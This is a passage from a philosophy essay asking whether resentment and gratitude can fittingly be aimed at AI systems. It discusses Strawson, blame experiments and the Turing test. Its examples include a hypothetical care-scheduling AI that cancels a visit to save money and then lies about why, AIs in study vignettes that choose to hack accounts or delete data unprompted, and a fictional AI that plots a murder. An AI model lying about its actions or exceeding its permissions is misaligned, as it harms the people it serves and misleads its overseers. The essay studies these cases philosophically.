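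Strawson might therefore have disliked the vocabulary of this discussion. But he also says that resentment is inappropriate towards some people and gives reasons, and the first premise relies on these judgements about particular cases. His claim about the framework doesn't show how far the framework extends. Even if human beings can't help resenting one another, that doesn't settle whether they should resent a robot.

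Strawson concedes in a footnote that we might be nearer to being purely rational creatures if the objective attitude dominated our relations with others, which counts against the premise. His only qualification is that it would not necessarily be rational to *choose* to become more purely rational. If he is right, the purely rational people whom Wolf imagined viewing her robot objectively might view their friends that way too.

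Tamler Sommers thinks they would be correct to do so. In *The Objective Attitude* he argues that nobody deserves praise or blame, because nobody is ultimately responsible for being the kind of person he is. He imagines a woman, Sally, who tries to live by this view. When a thief robs her house, she thinks resenting him makes no more sense than resenting a tree for falling on the house, though she still wants him in prison to deter others. When a stranger drives over to return her lost wallet, Sally thanks her warmly and is delighted that such people exist, but doesn't think the stranger deserves credit for being one of them.

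Sommers also rejects the comparison with induction because, he says, we have strong arguments that nobody deserves blame but no reason to think that induction is unreliable. He prefers a comparison with Joshua, an Orthodox Jew from Brooklyn who has felt deeply since childhood that God exists. Joshua agrees to swap books with an atheist friend, and after some years of reading, his faith has faded almost without his noticing, though he still feels guilty about not fasting on Yom Kippur. Sommers thinks our commitment to blame could fade in the same gradual and incomplete way.

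This would seriously weaken the argument about machines. Sally doesn't deny that people deliberate, make plans and sometimes respond to reasons, only that they deserve anything for it. So if Sommers is right, the objective attitude fits billions of rational agents, and the first premise is false of them. If "responsible agent" means someone who deserves praise or blame, the premise is trivially true, because there are no such agents. The conclusion that machines are not responsible agents might then be correct, but it would be equally true of people.

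Shabo replies with a dilemma. He compares Sally's attitude with that of a psychiatrist insulted by a severely disturbed patient. The psychiatrist attributes the insult to the illness and tries not to take it personally, though the same words from a colleague would offend her deeply. Suppose that one of Sally's closest friends betrays her trust. If she is hurt, and needs to know what the betrayal shows about her friend's feelings for her, she hasn't taken the objective attitude that Strawson described. If she isn't hurt, whatever her friend does, she lacks the kind of caring that Shabo thinks friendship requires.

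The dilemma is a good reason to doubt that Sally can have everything Sommers promises her. But it concerns what she would lose, and losing a friendship isn't evidence that somebody deserves blame, just as Ruth's better sleep isn't evidence that her surgeon is ill. Shabo accepts that the reactive attitudes might be both inescapable and unjustified. Bennett agrees with Strawson that we should decide whether to keep them by asking how bleak life would be without them, because no one has given a coherent account of any further fact about desert that could settle the question. That bleakness may be reason enough for human beings to go on resenting and thanking one another. But it doesn't help anyone infer from those attitudes what kind of thing a machine is, because for that the attitudes must be accurate as well as worth having.

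## Is the objective attitude the right one to take towards machines?

Berkich's second premise, that it is rational to take the objective attitude towards machines, now has to mean that no reactive attitude fits any machine. Nobody would dispute that none fits a thermostat, but philosophers disagree about whether any fits systems that hold conversations, make plans and reply to complaints.

Suppose Nadia uses an AI system to arrange the carers who visit her elderly father. To keep within its budget, the system cancels Tuesday's visit, and he goes without lunch. When Nadia asks what happened, it tells her the carer was ill. Nadia would have good reason to resent a human manager who did this.

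### What a machine would need

Resentment responds to the quality of someone's will, so for resentment to fit, the system would need something that could count as good or ill will towards Nadia's father. A human manager who cancels the visit knows that the old man will go hungry, but cares more about saving money. If the system only compares the costs of two timetables, it has no attitude towards him. We do resent managers who never think about people like him, but because they could have.

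The system would also have to understand what Nadia is demanding. When she complains to a human manager, he can see that she thinks her father deserved better. A system might treat the complaint only as a sign that she is about to cancel her subscription, and offer her a discount.

It would also have to be able to answer her. It might admit that she was right and keep next Tuesday's visit, or argue that she was wrong because another client needed the carer more. If nothing she says could affect what it does, its apology is only an output that tends to calm customers down.

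In *Statistically responsible artificial intelligences*, Smith and Vickers (2021) set out similar conditions, which they call core capacities. They add that a responsible being must itself be capable of reactive attitudes, so that it can demand goodwill as well as understand others' demands for it. On their view, Nadia could fittingly resent the system for lying to her only if it could resent her for lying to it.

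Good behaviour alone would not meet these conditions. In *Moral Difference between Humans and Robots*, Ho describes robots that follow moral rules as well as people do but have no emotions, consciousness or sense of self. He says that such a robot would be morally faulty if it saw a child drowning and did nothing, because it would have failed to do what there was reason to do. But he does not include these robots in the relationships in which even strangers can expect goodwill from one another. In his example, Jane falls on some stairs and resents a stranger, Charlie, who sees that she needs help and walks away. By Ho's reasoning, a robot that did the same would have failed to meet a standard without withholding any goodwill.

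### Tollon's defence of the objective attitude

In *Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes*, Tollon (2022) argues that the objective attitude is appropriate even towards AI systems that look like agents. He draws on David Shoemaker's view that we hold people responsible in three ways, each with its own reactive attitudes.

*Attributability* concerns character. We admire or disdain people for what they care about and stand for, so we don't disdain a considerate man for snapping at his partner during a bad month at work. Tollon says that machines don't care about anything, and that any values they appear to hold come from the people who designed and deployed them.

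*Answerability* concerns judgement. A doctor can justify a treatment by appealing to the standards of medicine. According to Tollon, a diagnostic program can only supply technical information about how it reached its output, and the doctor who uses this information makes the judgement.

*Accountability* concerns regard for others, and the attitudes associated with it are resentment and indignation. Tollon imagines that his phone fails as he is about to buy running shoes at a discount. His anger makes sense as frustration, because he wanted the shoes, but it would be absurd to want revenge on the phone. Vengeful anger fits only someone who could have taken his interests into account, and Tollon argues that existing AI systems cannot weigh anyone's interests.

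These reasons are of the right kind, because they concern the machines themselves. But Tollon applies them only to "currently existing" systems, and he published the paper a few months before the release of ChatGPT. Nadia's system could now tell her in fluent English that another client had just come out of hospital and needed the carer more, which is a justification and not merely technical information. A sceptic must now say that the system didn't really act on the reason it gave. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) reports such a view, that AI systems at most act in accordance with reasons, never for them.

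Tollon's distinctions also show that the premise has to rule out more than resentment. He agrees with Shoemaker that resentment may not fit a psychopath, who can't appreciate why what he did was wrong, but that we can still disdain his character and expect him to explain himself. If one attitude can fit a person when another doesn't, the same could be true of machines, so proving that Nadia's resentment doesn't fit the system would not prove that disdain doesn't fit it either. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly separates the questions of whether an AI system's performance shows that it really has understanding, consciousness or moral competence.

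### Weak and strong AI

Smith and Vickers distinguish *weak AI*, which may imitate human behaviour perfectly but has no will or inner life, from *strong AI*, which behaves like a normal agent and has both. They hold that weak AI is always exempt from responsibility, however convincingly it responds to a rebuke, and that resenting it would be like blaming a coffee table for your bruised knee. But they think a strong AI with the right emotional capacities would be responsible for what it did. It would differ from us only in being artificial, and they don't think this matters morally.

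If they are right, the second premise is false of some machines that people might build, and is at most true of the machines that already exist. In 2021, they judged that strong AI was still distant.

Smith and Vickers illustrate the missing capacities with Winston, an AI assistant in Dan Brown's novel *Origin*. Winston arranges for someone to murder its owner during a live broadcast, because it has worked out that this is the most efficient way to publicise his announcement. Winston has no empathy and can't understand what is wrong with the plan, so they do not count it as strong AI. Yet it has a goal, compares ways of reaching it and carries out an elaborate plan. Even if the objective attitude is the only one that fits Winston, it is hard to believe that the gunman alone planned the murder.

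To decide which capacities matter, Smith and Vickers follow the philosopher Pamela Hieronymi, who interprets Strawson as appealing to the capacities that are statistically ordinary in the actual moral community. They consider the objection that if AI systems came to take part in most moral decisions, their capacities might become the ordinary ones. They reply that if 55% of the world's population were three or younger, we still wouldn't blame a three-year-old for murder. The reply is convincing, but it suggests that ordinariness isn't what matters. We exempt the three-year-old because of what she can't yet understand, which doesn't depend on how common three-year-olds are.

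The claim that weak AI is exempt is true by definition, so Nadia can't use it to work out which kind of system she is dealing with. Smith and Vickers point out that we hold our neighbours responsible even though we can't look inside them either. For machines, they recommend the standard that researchers use for octopuses, whose last common ancestor with us lived about 600 million years ago. The researchers credit an octopus with a human-like capacity only when they can't explain its behaviour any other way.

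This standard may be too strict for systems that learn from human writing. A language model has learned from a vast number of human apologies, so imitation will nearly always be another possible explanation for what it says. If an octopus seemed to apologise, imitation would be an unlikely explanation, because it has never read an apology. A machine that really was sorry might never meet the standard by talking. Evidence about how it works, or about whether it keeps its promises when nobody reminds it, would be more useful.

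### Must the machine feel anything?

Smith and Vickers require emotions because they think reactive attitudes partly consist of emotions. Other philosophers add that praise and censure make sense only for a being that can feel something like pride or shame. In *Robots and reactive attitudes*, Antill (2024) argues that an AI system with sophisticated enough functions could be an appropriate object of reactive attitudes such as love, and so of moral concern, even if it were not conscious. This contradicts the usual assumption that moral status requires consciousness.

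The example of companies gives his view some support. Smith and Vickers discuss the philosopher Deborah Tollefsen, who argues that people resent tobacco companies themselves for lying about cigarettes, not just the individual executives. She thinks this can be appropriate because a company gathers information, deliberates and can respond to moral criticism. It is hard to believe that a company feels any shame beyond that of the people in it. If resentment towards the company can be appropriate anyway, then the target of resentment doesn't need feelings of its own. But a company's decisions involve people who can be ashamed of them, which may be why moral criticism of a company isn't pointless, and there may be no such people in a machine.

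Antill's example of love also supports less than it might seem to, because some kinds of love are compatible with the objective attitude. Parents love a newborn baby and owe her a great deal of moral concern, but nobody should resent her for crying at night. A machine could likewise deserve love and protection without being a responsible agent. To undermine the second premise, Antill would need an example of love in which it matters how the other party regards you.

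### A stance in between

In *Rage Against the Machine*, a 2023 post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, Elizabeth Cargile Williams proposes a third stance, between the objective attitude and full participation in a relationship. Williams gets angry at supermarket self-checkout machines, loves the *New York Times* word game Spelling Bee, and resents LinkedIn for its constant notifications. Williams also finds ChatGPT disturbing in much the same way as a con artist, because it sounds truthful but has no concern for truth.

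Some of these feelings are at least partly about people. The checkout machine keeps stopping Williams because a company wants to prevent theft. But ChatGPT's makers don't directly determine its replies, so Williams thinks the feelings it provokes are about the machine itself. The third stance would let us appraise such a machine and be personally involved with it without holding it fully responsible. Full participation would require us and the machine to reason with each other and work out together what each can expect, and Williams thinks ChatGPT can only act out such an exchange.

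It isn't obvious that all of these reactions need a new stance. Strawson's objective attitude can include the love of a game, and Williams compares some of the reactions to our moral judgements about art. A reader can find a novel dishonest without thinking that the book has wronged her. Yet someone who rightly finds a chatbot manipulative is doing more than noting that it needs repair. If the third stance is sometimes the right one, the objective attitude is not always the right one, and the second premise is false. A defender of that premise could say instead that machines fall outside full participation, but then he would have to revise the first premise to match.

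### Do people blame and thank AI systems?

Many people blame machines, at least when researchers ask. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) ran five experiments in which participants from Britain and the United States read a short story about bank accounts being hacked and rated each party's blame from 0 to 100. In the first experiment, 50 people read about a user who tells an AI system to make money, which the system decides to do by hacking. On average, they gave the system 78 and the user 45. The next two experiments had about 160 participants each and varied which decisions each party made.

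| What happens in the story | Average blame for the AI | Average blame for the human |
|---|---|---|
| The human orders the hacking and the AI does it | 47 | 87 |
| The human asks for money and the AI chooses hacking | 74 | 50 |
| The AI decides by itself to seek money and to hack | 73 | 49 |
| The AI orders the hacking and the human does it | 57 | 87 |
| The AI asks for money and the human chooses hacking | 25 | 94 |

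Participants rated an AI that obeyed an order to hack at 47 and a human who obeyed the same order at 87. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see the AI as less free to refuse. This resembles how we excuse someone who acted under another person's control, and it suggests the participants were thinking about whose choice it was.

Their final experiment makes this less certain. It split the AI into a language model, which worked out how to hack the accounts, and a separate tool, which followed the model's directions. When the human had asked only for money, participants rated the tool's blame at 79 and the language model's at 70. If the ratings measured ill will, the language model should have scored higher, because it planned the crime. The participants may instead have been rating how directly each part caused the harm.

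Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors. Each read two of four stories about accidental harm and divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed an AI system, the user and the system itself. Of the 190 whose answers passed a check, 69 (36%) gave the system some of the fault at least once. One gave it 65% because it had deleted a business's data without checking with anyone first.

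The researchers then told the jurors that an AI system is not a legal person and can't bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. In 73% of the cases where a juror had blamed the system, at least some of its share moved to the victim or the user instead of the company. The figure is 27% on a measure that allows for everyone's share growing in proportion. But the shares had to add up to 100, so the jurors had to reassign the system's share, and we can't infer much about their feelings from where they put it.

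At the end of the study, Nguyen and colleagues asked participants about the AI systems they use every day. Two-thirds rated these systems' capacity for both pain and pleasure at zero. Participants who thought the systems more capable of feeling, or of planning and self-control, were at most slightly more likely to have put more fault on the AI in the story. The comparison is imperfect because the questions were about different systems, but blaming an AI doesn't seem to depend much on believing that it has a mind.

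Legal fault also differs from anger. *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas* reports an experiment in which participants felt more anger and less sympathy towards an AI driver than a human one. But *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* describes earlier research in which people blamed humans more than AI systems for the same harmful action, and blamed the AI's designers instead of the AI. Carro and Lagnado also describe the earlier evidence as mixed. Studies of self-driving cars tend to find more blame for the machine, while a study set on a farm found less blame for a robot than for a person or a company that made the same decision.

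Gratitude is easier to produce. TUN's *Why We Feel Grateful Toward AI and Nature* reports five online experiments with more than 2,000 Americans, led by Yen-Ping Chang of the University of Tasmania. In one, some participants read a passage about computers whose "minds" are getting smarter, while others read a neutral description. Across the experiments, describing computers or the Amazon rainforest in human terms made people more grateful to them. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that gratitude can also affect what people do. In three studies, one of them in the field, people who had received help from a robot became more willing to help that robot, and in the last two they also became more willing to help other people.

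In ordinary use, though, people seldom thank a chatbot. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) classified 250,000 conversations by the user's tone. In 81.5% the user was blunt, giving terse commands. Only 5.6% were polite, with a "please", a "thank you" or some sign of appreciation, and 0.9% were rude. *No Universal Courtesy* (2026) reports a controlled experiment with 1,684 people in which politeness faded faster with an AI than with a human partner, though a human-looking avatar slowed the decline. People who do say thank you may not be grateful, since *How To Do Things With Prompts* (2026) mentions habit and "futuristic caution" as possible motives.

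*She's Like a Person but Better* (2025) draws on a survey of 204 people and interviews with 30 heavy users of ChatGPT and Replika, a companion chatbot. Many had formed strong bonds with a chatbot even though they insisted it was not a person.

### From what people feel to what is fitting

These experiments can't show that an attitude towards a machine is fitting, because on the account of fit that the argument needs, fit depends on the machine. Chang's participants became more grateful to the rainforest after reading a few sentences about it, but the sentences didn't change the forest. If it had no goodwill towards them before, it had none afterwards, and the same is true of the computers.

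Some philosophers reject this way of separating feelings from facts. Smith and Vickers report that Mark Coeckelbergh wants us to stop asking which properties AI systems have and look at how we relate to them in particular social settings. On a bolder version of this idea, a machine counts as autonomous when members of the moral community respond to its actions with reactive attitudes. Autonomy then doesn't consist in the right internal organisation, so experiments on resentment and gratitude would be evidence about the machines themselves. Torrance (2014) contrasts this kind of position with realism, the view that there is a correct answer to whether something is conscious or has moral value, even if nobody could ever discover it.

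The view has some appeal, since we learn to treat one another as responsible by living together, not by inspecting one another's minds. Smith and Vickers accept this, but they think facts about the target still matter. They imagine that someone with a severe developmental disability, but no visible sign of it, harms you. You resent him, and then you learn about the disability. You would conclude that your resentment had been an understandable mistake all along, not that he had stopped being responsible when you found out.

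Our reactions can go wrong in other ways. *Dangerous liaisons* (2025) points out that developers build social AI to evoke moral responses, so the responses can't by themselves establish what the AI deserves. *Who is responsible?* (2025), a paper on blame for robots' errors, cites the philosopher Kate Manne's observation that reactive attitudes often follow differences in power. A customer may resent a waitress for not smiling at him, but that doesn't mean she owed him a smile.

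It is also unclear which practice would settle the matter. Jurors in Nguyen's study were divided, with about a third giving an AI some of the fault. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* found that players in Japan tended to feel worse than players in the United States after exploiting a partner in a cooperation game, and that this difference was larger when the partner was an AI. If a community's attitudes determine whether a machine is a mere device or something that people can wrong, the answer could differ between the two countries for the same program.

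A defender of the view can reply that a practice includes the ways people correct their first reactions. You might stop resenting a man who trod on your hand, for example, when you learn that somebody pushed him. This view is more plausible, but surveys of first reactions can't test it, and the corrections depend on facts about the man. With AI systems, people often don't know which facts to look for. Rebera (2024), in *Reactive Attitudes and AI-Agents*, argues that we make sense of an injury partly by keeping or withdrawing our reactive attitudes as we learn more about whoever caused it. He thinks that when an AI system disrupts this process, its victims can suffer a second harm because they can't make sense of the first.

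Nadia could easily end up in this position. If an engineer shows her that the system only compared two costs, she has reason to direct her resentment at the company that set it up that way. But if the engineer finds that the system took account of her father's lunch, predicted that he would go hungry, and ranked his hunger below the saving, she may have reason to resent the system too, provided that such a ranking can amount to ill will without feeling.

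## What changes when the argument says machines could never be agents?

Berkich's three-line argument concerns existing machines. Someone could accept it and still expect engineers to build a machine next year that people can fittingly blame or thank. Many sceptics want to rule that out. In *Why Computers Can't Act* (1981), the American philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker set out to show that machines cannot act, but her argument about self-consciousness concludes only that "machines are not agents". Berkich points out that "cannot act" is a much stronger claim, and that Baker needs the word "necessarily" in her premise about machines to reach it.

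Berkich strengthens the argument about the objective attitude in the same way:

1. Necessarily, if something is an agent, it is not rational to take the objective attitude towards it.
2. Necessarily, it is rational to take the objective attitude towards machines.
3. So machines cannot be agents.

### The argument in possible worlds

Philosophers usually explain "necessarily" in terms of *possible worlds*. A possible world is a way things could have been, complete in every detail. There is one in which you got up later this morning, and another in which life never developed on earth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012) defines a proposition as necessary if it is true in all possible worlds, possible if it is true in some, and contingent if it is true in some but not all.

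Logicians write □ for "in every possible world", ∀x for "for everything x", → for "if ... then" and ¬ for "not". Let Mx mean that x is a machine, Ax that x is an agent, and Rx that x is rationally viewed with the objective attitude. As before, the safest way to understand Rx is that no other attitude fits x. The argument then looks like this:

- The premise about agents: □∀x(Ax→¬Rx)
- The premise about machines: □∀x(Mx→Rx)
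- The conclusion: □∀x(Mx→¬Ax)

The conclusion follows in a few steps.

1. Pick any possible world, w, and anything in it, d.
2. The premise about machines is true in every world, so in w, if d is a machine, only the objective attitude fits it: Md→Rd.
3. The premise about agents is also true in every world, so in w, if d is an agent, the objective attitude is not the only one that fits it: Ad→¬Rd.
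4. Suppose that d is a machine in w. Then Rd, by step 2.
5. If d were also an agent, step 3 would give ¬Rd, which contradicts Rd. So d is not an agent.
6. So in w, if d is a machine, it is not an agent: Md→¬Ad.
7. Since d could have been anything in w, ∀x(Mx→¬Ax) is true in w. Since w could have been any world, □∀x(Mx→¬Ax).

If "agent" means "responsible agent", the premise about agents is true almost by definition, and whatever is true by definition is true in every possible world. The modal argument then depends on whether the premise about machines is also true in every possible world.

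That premise would have to be true in other possible worlds as well as ours. Suppose there are only two possible worlds, each containing one delivery robot and nothing else.

| | Is it a machine? | Is the objective attitude the only one that fits? | Is it an agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot in our world | Yes | Yes | No |
| The robot in the other world | Yes | No | Yes |

The premise about agents is true in both worlds, because the second robot is the only agent in either, and the objective attitude is not the only one that fits it. The premise about machines is also true in our world. Yet machines *can* be agents, because the robot in the other world is one. Inferring from these premises that machines could never be agents is like inferring that a woman could not be president of the United States because every president so far has been a man.

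### Could this machine have been an agent?

"Machines cannot be agents" can mean that in no possible world is anything both a machine and an agent (□∀x(Mx→¬Ax)). The derivation proves this if its premises are true. The sentence can also mean that no actual machine could have been an agent, whatever had happened to it (∀x(Mx→□¬Ax)).

Even if nothing could be both a machine and an agent, a particular machine might have been an agent by not being a machine. Similarly, nobody can be both a bachelor and married, but Tom, who is a bachelor, could have married last spring, and then he wouldn't have been a bachelor.

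To rule this out, the argument needs the further premise that machines are *essentially* machines (∀x(Mx→□Mx)). If that is true, Nadia's care-scheduling system is a machine in every world where it exists. Since nothing is both a machine and an agent in any world, the system isn't an agent in any of those worlds.

Some properties do seem to be essential in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a wooden desk. A desk in another possible world made of something else arguably could not be that desk, however similar it looked. The encyclopedia entry *Modality, Philosophy and Metaphysics of* mentions a brick, which is concrete and arguably could not have been abstract, as a set of numbers is.

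Whether being a machine is an essential property depends on what makes something a machine. If something is a machine partly because somebody made it, the property may well be essential, since a robot built in a factory could hardly have come about naturally. But some people think that a machine must also be lifeless. On that view, a robot would no longer be a machine if technicians replaced its processors, one at a time, with living nerve tissue. If the robot survived this, being a machine was never essential to it, and the modal conclusion would not settle whether it had become an agent. If instead the robot ceased to exist and something new took its place, this example would not threaten the further premise.

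An engineer who wants to know whether anyone could ever build a machine agent can ignore this complication, because the derivation settles that question. But the complication matters if Nadia wants to know whether the system that forgot her father's lunch could one day become an agent.

### What kind of "cannot"?

People use "cannot" for many kinds of impossibility. In examples from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, you can't get from London to New York in less than an hour, because nobody has built a fast enough plane. Nothing can travel faster than light, because a law of nature forbids it. And nobody can be a married bachelor, because of what "bachelor" means. If the only reason machines can't be agents is that nobody has built a capable enough one, the modal argument adds almost nothing to Berkich's "to date".

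On one stronger reading, the premise about machines is *conceptually* necessary, or true because of what the words mean. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemology of Modality* gives the example that triangles have three sides. Anyone who denies this hasn't understood the word "triangle". But many of Carro and Lagnado's participants blamed an AI system for hacking bank accounts. Even if they were wrong about the system, they don't seem to have misunderstood the word "machine".

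A defender could define a "machine" as something that only the objective attitude fits. The premise would then be true by definition, but the argument would beg the question, because nobody could tell whether Nadia's system was a "machine" in this sense without first finding out whether any reactive attitude fits it.

Critics of the premise also need more than a consistent description of a remorseful machine, which proves very little about whether there could really be one. According to the same entry, even a flat earth is conceptually possible, since no truth about the concepts rules it out.

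*Metaphysical* necessity is more promising for the defender because it depends on what things are, not on what words mean. The standard example is gold. A substance without atomic number 79 would not be gold, even if it looked the same, but chemists had to discover this in the laboratory. Perhaps machines, by their nature, lack something that blame requires, even though we can't learn this by thinking about what the words mean.

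But the comparison with gold is not very close. All gold has the same atomic structure, which explains how it behaves. A thermostat, a loom and a chatbot share no such structure. They were all made by somebody and all work mechanically, so a defender would have to show that one of these facts excludes agency. Several philosophers have tried. Long, as we saw, thinks that only living things have minds, Baker argues that machines lack a first-person perspective, and Berkich sets out an argument that anything designed and programmed has no agency of its own. If one of these arguments succeeded, it would support the premise about machines. But it would also show directly that machines can't be agents of the relevant kind, so appealing to the objective attitude would add little.

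The premise could also be *physically* necessary, if the laws of nature prevented anyone from building a machine that a reactive attitude would fit. It is hard to think what such a law would be. Human brains obey the same laws as everything else, and people understand complaints and change their minds. A law that stopped artefacts from doing this would have to apply to an arrangement of matter only if somebody had put it together.

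The argument establishes its conclusion only for worlds where both premises are true. If the premise about machines were a physical necessity, true only in worlds with our laws of nature, we could conclude only that machines are not agents in those worlds. Some philosophers think that our laws hold in every metaphysically possible world, which would remove this limit, but their view is very controversial.

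### Evidence that varies between worlds

A different use of "cannot" can make the modal premise look better supported than it is. Someone who says "Mary can't be in London, because she would have called me" means that their evidence rules it out, not that the laws of nature or Mary's essence do. A friend who has just had coffee with Mary in Soho has different evidence, and given that evidence it isn't even likely that she is elsewhere.

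"Machines can't be agents" may likewise mean that, given what we know about machines, they aren't agents. This could be reasonable without supporting the claim about every possible world, because people in other worlds have other evidence. Suppose that in one of them Nadia's system admits that it cancelled the visit to save money. It argues with her about whether this was fair and comes to agree that it wasn't. It promises not to do it again and keeps that promise for the next ten years, even when nobody is checking and breaking it would be cheaper. Engineers examine the system and find that it isn't replaying stored apologies, and that what Nadia said changed the weight it gives to people like her father. In that world, it would be much harder to defend the view that only the objective attitude is rational.

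If a reactive attitude fits that system, the premise about machines is false, because one exception is enough to refute a claim about every possible machine. A defender must therefore say that the attitude wouldn't fit, and that everyone in that world who resented or thanked the system would be mistaken. That may be true, but we can't establish it by pointing out how badly the machines in our own world behave.

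In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) asked whether "there are imaginable computers which would do well" in his test, not whether all digital computers or the existing ones would. He also tried to explain why people are so sure of what machines will never do. A man sees thousands of machines and finds that they are ugly, that each has one narrow purpose, and that they are useless for anything even slightly different. He naturally concludes that these are "necessary properties of machines in general". Turing compares this to the way most English children decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French.

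### Machines and the Turing test

Berkich suggests that the premise about machines might be necessarily true if machines could never pass the Turing test, because he holds that any argument against the possibility of machine intelligence is also an argument against the possibility of machine agency. In 1950 people could only speculate about whether a machine could pass, but researchers have now run the test many times.

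In Turing's original game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and has to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead him. Turing then asks whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. In the version that is now standard, the interrogator talks to a person and a machine at the same time, and each tries to persuade him that it is the human.

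In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) used this version in 1,023 five-minute games with students in San Diego and people recruited online. They told some of the language models to adopt the persona of an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. They gave others only some background information and an instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. They also included ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, to check that the interrogators weren't just guessing. They later ran 396 fifteen-minute games. The table shows how often the interrogator picked the machine as the human, where guessing would give 50%.

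| System | Five-minute games | Fifteen-minute games |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with the persona | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5 with the persona | not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with the persona | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without the persona | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5 without the persona | 36% | not tested |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without the persona | 21% | not tested |

In the five-minute games, interrogators judged GPT-4.5 with its persona to be the human much more often than they did the real person. Jones and Bergen explain this result by saying that interrogators compare each player with their own idea of how humans and machines behave. A machine can match their idea of a human better than a real person does. Some interrogators picked ELIZA because it was ruder than they expected an AI to be.

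Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, got the opposite result. With no time limit, interrogators correctly identified GPT-4-Turbo as the machine in 36 of 37 games. In Turing's original game, with a man imitating a woman, they were right in only 16 of 37. The researchers conclude that it is premature to say that language models have passed, and suspect that short time limits explain the earlier successes. But GPT-4-Turbo is older than the models that passed, and its instructions told it to use formal language, which would not have helped it sound like a student.

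Time limits can't be the whole explanation, because a newer model has since passed without one. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, tested ChatGPT 5.2 in Finnish, in games lasting 30 to 100 minutes. They expected it to fail because there is much less Finnish than English for a model to learn from. Of the 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 wrong and 3 undecided. Many judges took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author, but only 2 of the 23 judgements made on this basis were correct. The study is small, and the researchers helped the model by telling it how long the human's answer was, but it seems unlikely that these judges only needed more time.

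Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, tried the harder task of having a machine imitate a particular person. They gave a language model access to ten years of one researcher's messages and asked the researcher's friends and colleagues to judge who was the researcher. Judges chose the system over a friend pretending to be the researcher in 7 of 10 rounds, and the real researcher over the system in 13 of 20. With so few rounds, neither result differs reliably from guessing.

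Machines can pass the standard Turing test, so Berkich's suggested reason for the modal premise is no longer available, but that doesn't give us a reason to reject the premise. Interrogators in Jones and Bergen's five-minute games mostly made small talk, and tested the players' knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games. Jones and Bergen suggest that the test measures how humanlike a system seems, which is less than intelligence and much less than responsibility. *Can machines be people* argues that machines would need to be capable of a far richer and subtler range of relationships than the test involves before they could become persons. For example, whether to resent a colleague for lying about you depends partly on whether he will take your complaint seriously next week, which you can't learn from five minutes of pleasant conversation.

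Berkich's suggestion would have been doubtful even if every machine had failed. A toddler is a minimal agent, but she would do very badly in the Turing test. Responsible agents can fail imitation games too. Segersven and Henttonen mention earlier research in which second-generation Finnish Somalis struggled to pass as members of the Finnish majority. Nobody would infer that they can't be blamed or thanked. Turing accepted that a machine might do something that deserved to be called thinking but was very different from what a person does. He called this objection to his test "a very strong one", and answered only that it needn't trouble us if a machine passes.

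### A human being assembled in a laboratory

A better test of the modal premise is an artificial human being. Suppose a laboratory builds an exact physical copy of Nadia, molecule by molecule. The copy wakes up, seems to remember her father's missed lunch, and rings the company in a rage. A technician later tells her that she made the clerk cry. She thinks about it, decides the clerk wasn't to blame, and rings back to apologise.

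It is hard to believe that only the objective attitude fits her. She can understand a complaint, consider whether it is fair and act on her answer, with the same feelings as Nadia. Yet somebody made her, and her body works by physical mechanism, so she is a machine on the definition used here. If so, the premise about machines is false in every world where such a laboratory succeeds. This matters even though no laboratory in our world can do it, because the premise is about every possible world.

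A defender could deny that the copy is a machine. Turing considered a similar case when deciding which machines to allow in his game. He wanted to allow every kind of engineering but exclude "men born in the usual manner". He noted, however, that it is probably possible to rear a complete person from a single skin cell, and thought we wouldn't want to call this "constructing a thinking machine". So he allowed only digital computers.

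The defender can do the same, but then the argument is no longer about machines in general. If the copy isn't a machine because she is made of flesh, the defender needs to explain why flesh matters, which is the question Putnam raised with his two androids. If she isn't a machine because nobody programmed her, then programming has to be what rules out agency, and the defender should state that in the premise.

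Another reply is that the copy is a machine but has no mind, perhaps because a laboratory can't make a soul. Turing thought this reply unfairly limited God, who could presumably give a soul to anything He liked, including an elephant with a suitable brain. In Turing's view, people who built thinking machines would no more usurp God's powers than parents do, because they would only be "providing mansions for the souls that He creates".

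Some philosophers who don't mention souls also deny that the physical facts about a body guarantee the mental ones. If they are right, there may be a possible world in which the copy of Nadia has no thoughts or feelings. But the modal premise requires the copy to lack a mind in *every* possible world, and the view that bodies don't guarantee minds gives no reason to believe this. It seems that a body that doesn't guarantee a mind could just as easily have one, as most of us suppose Nadia's does.

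The copy's short history may raise a more serious doubt. On the externalist theories of responsibility described earlier, it matters how someone came to have her values, and the copy acquired all of hers at once. On her first morning, it might be unfair to hold her short temper against her. But ten years later she will have had many chances to think about her temper and do something about it, and she will have made friends, broken promises and forgiven people. If resentment is a fitting response to her at that point, then a reactive attitude fits at least one machine, and the premise is false.

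### If human beings are machines

Some philosophers think we don't need an imaginary laboratory, because we are machines ourselves. John Searle's answer to whether a machine could think is "obviously, yes. We are precisely such machines" (organism.earth, *All quotes from John Searle's*). If a machine is any physical system that can perform certain functions, human beings are machines. Since some human beings are agents, some machines are agents. This would refute even the plain version of Berkich's argument, which is only about our world.

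Searle thinks that manipulating symbols according to formal rules can't by itself give them meaning, and that a mechanism's states can be *about* something only if it has causal powers equal to the brain's. If he is right, no computer could have beliefs or desires just by running the right program. But an artefact with the right causal powers could have them, whether or not it also ran a program. His position therefore counts against agency in many existing machines, but it doesn't rule out agency in every possible machine.

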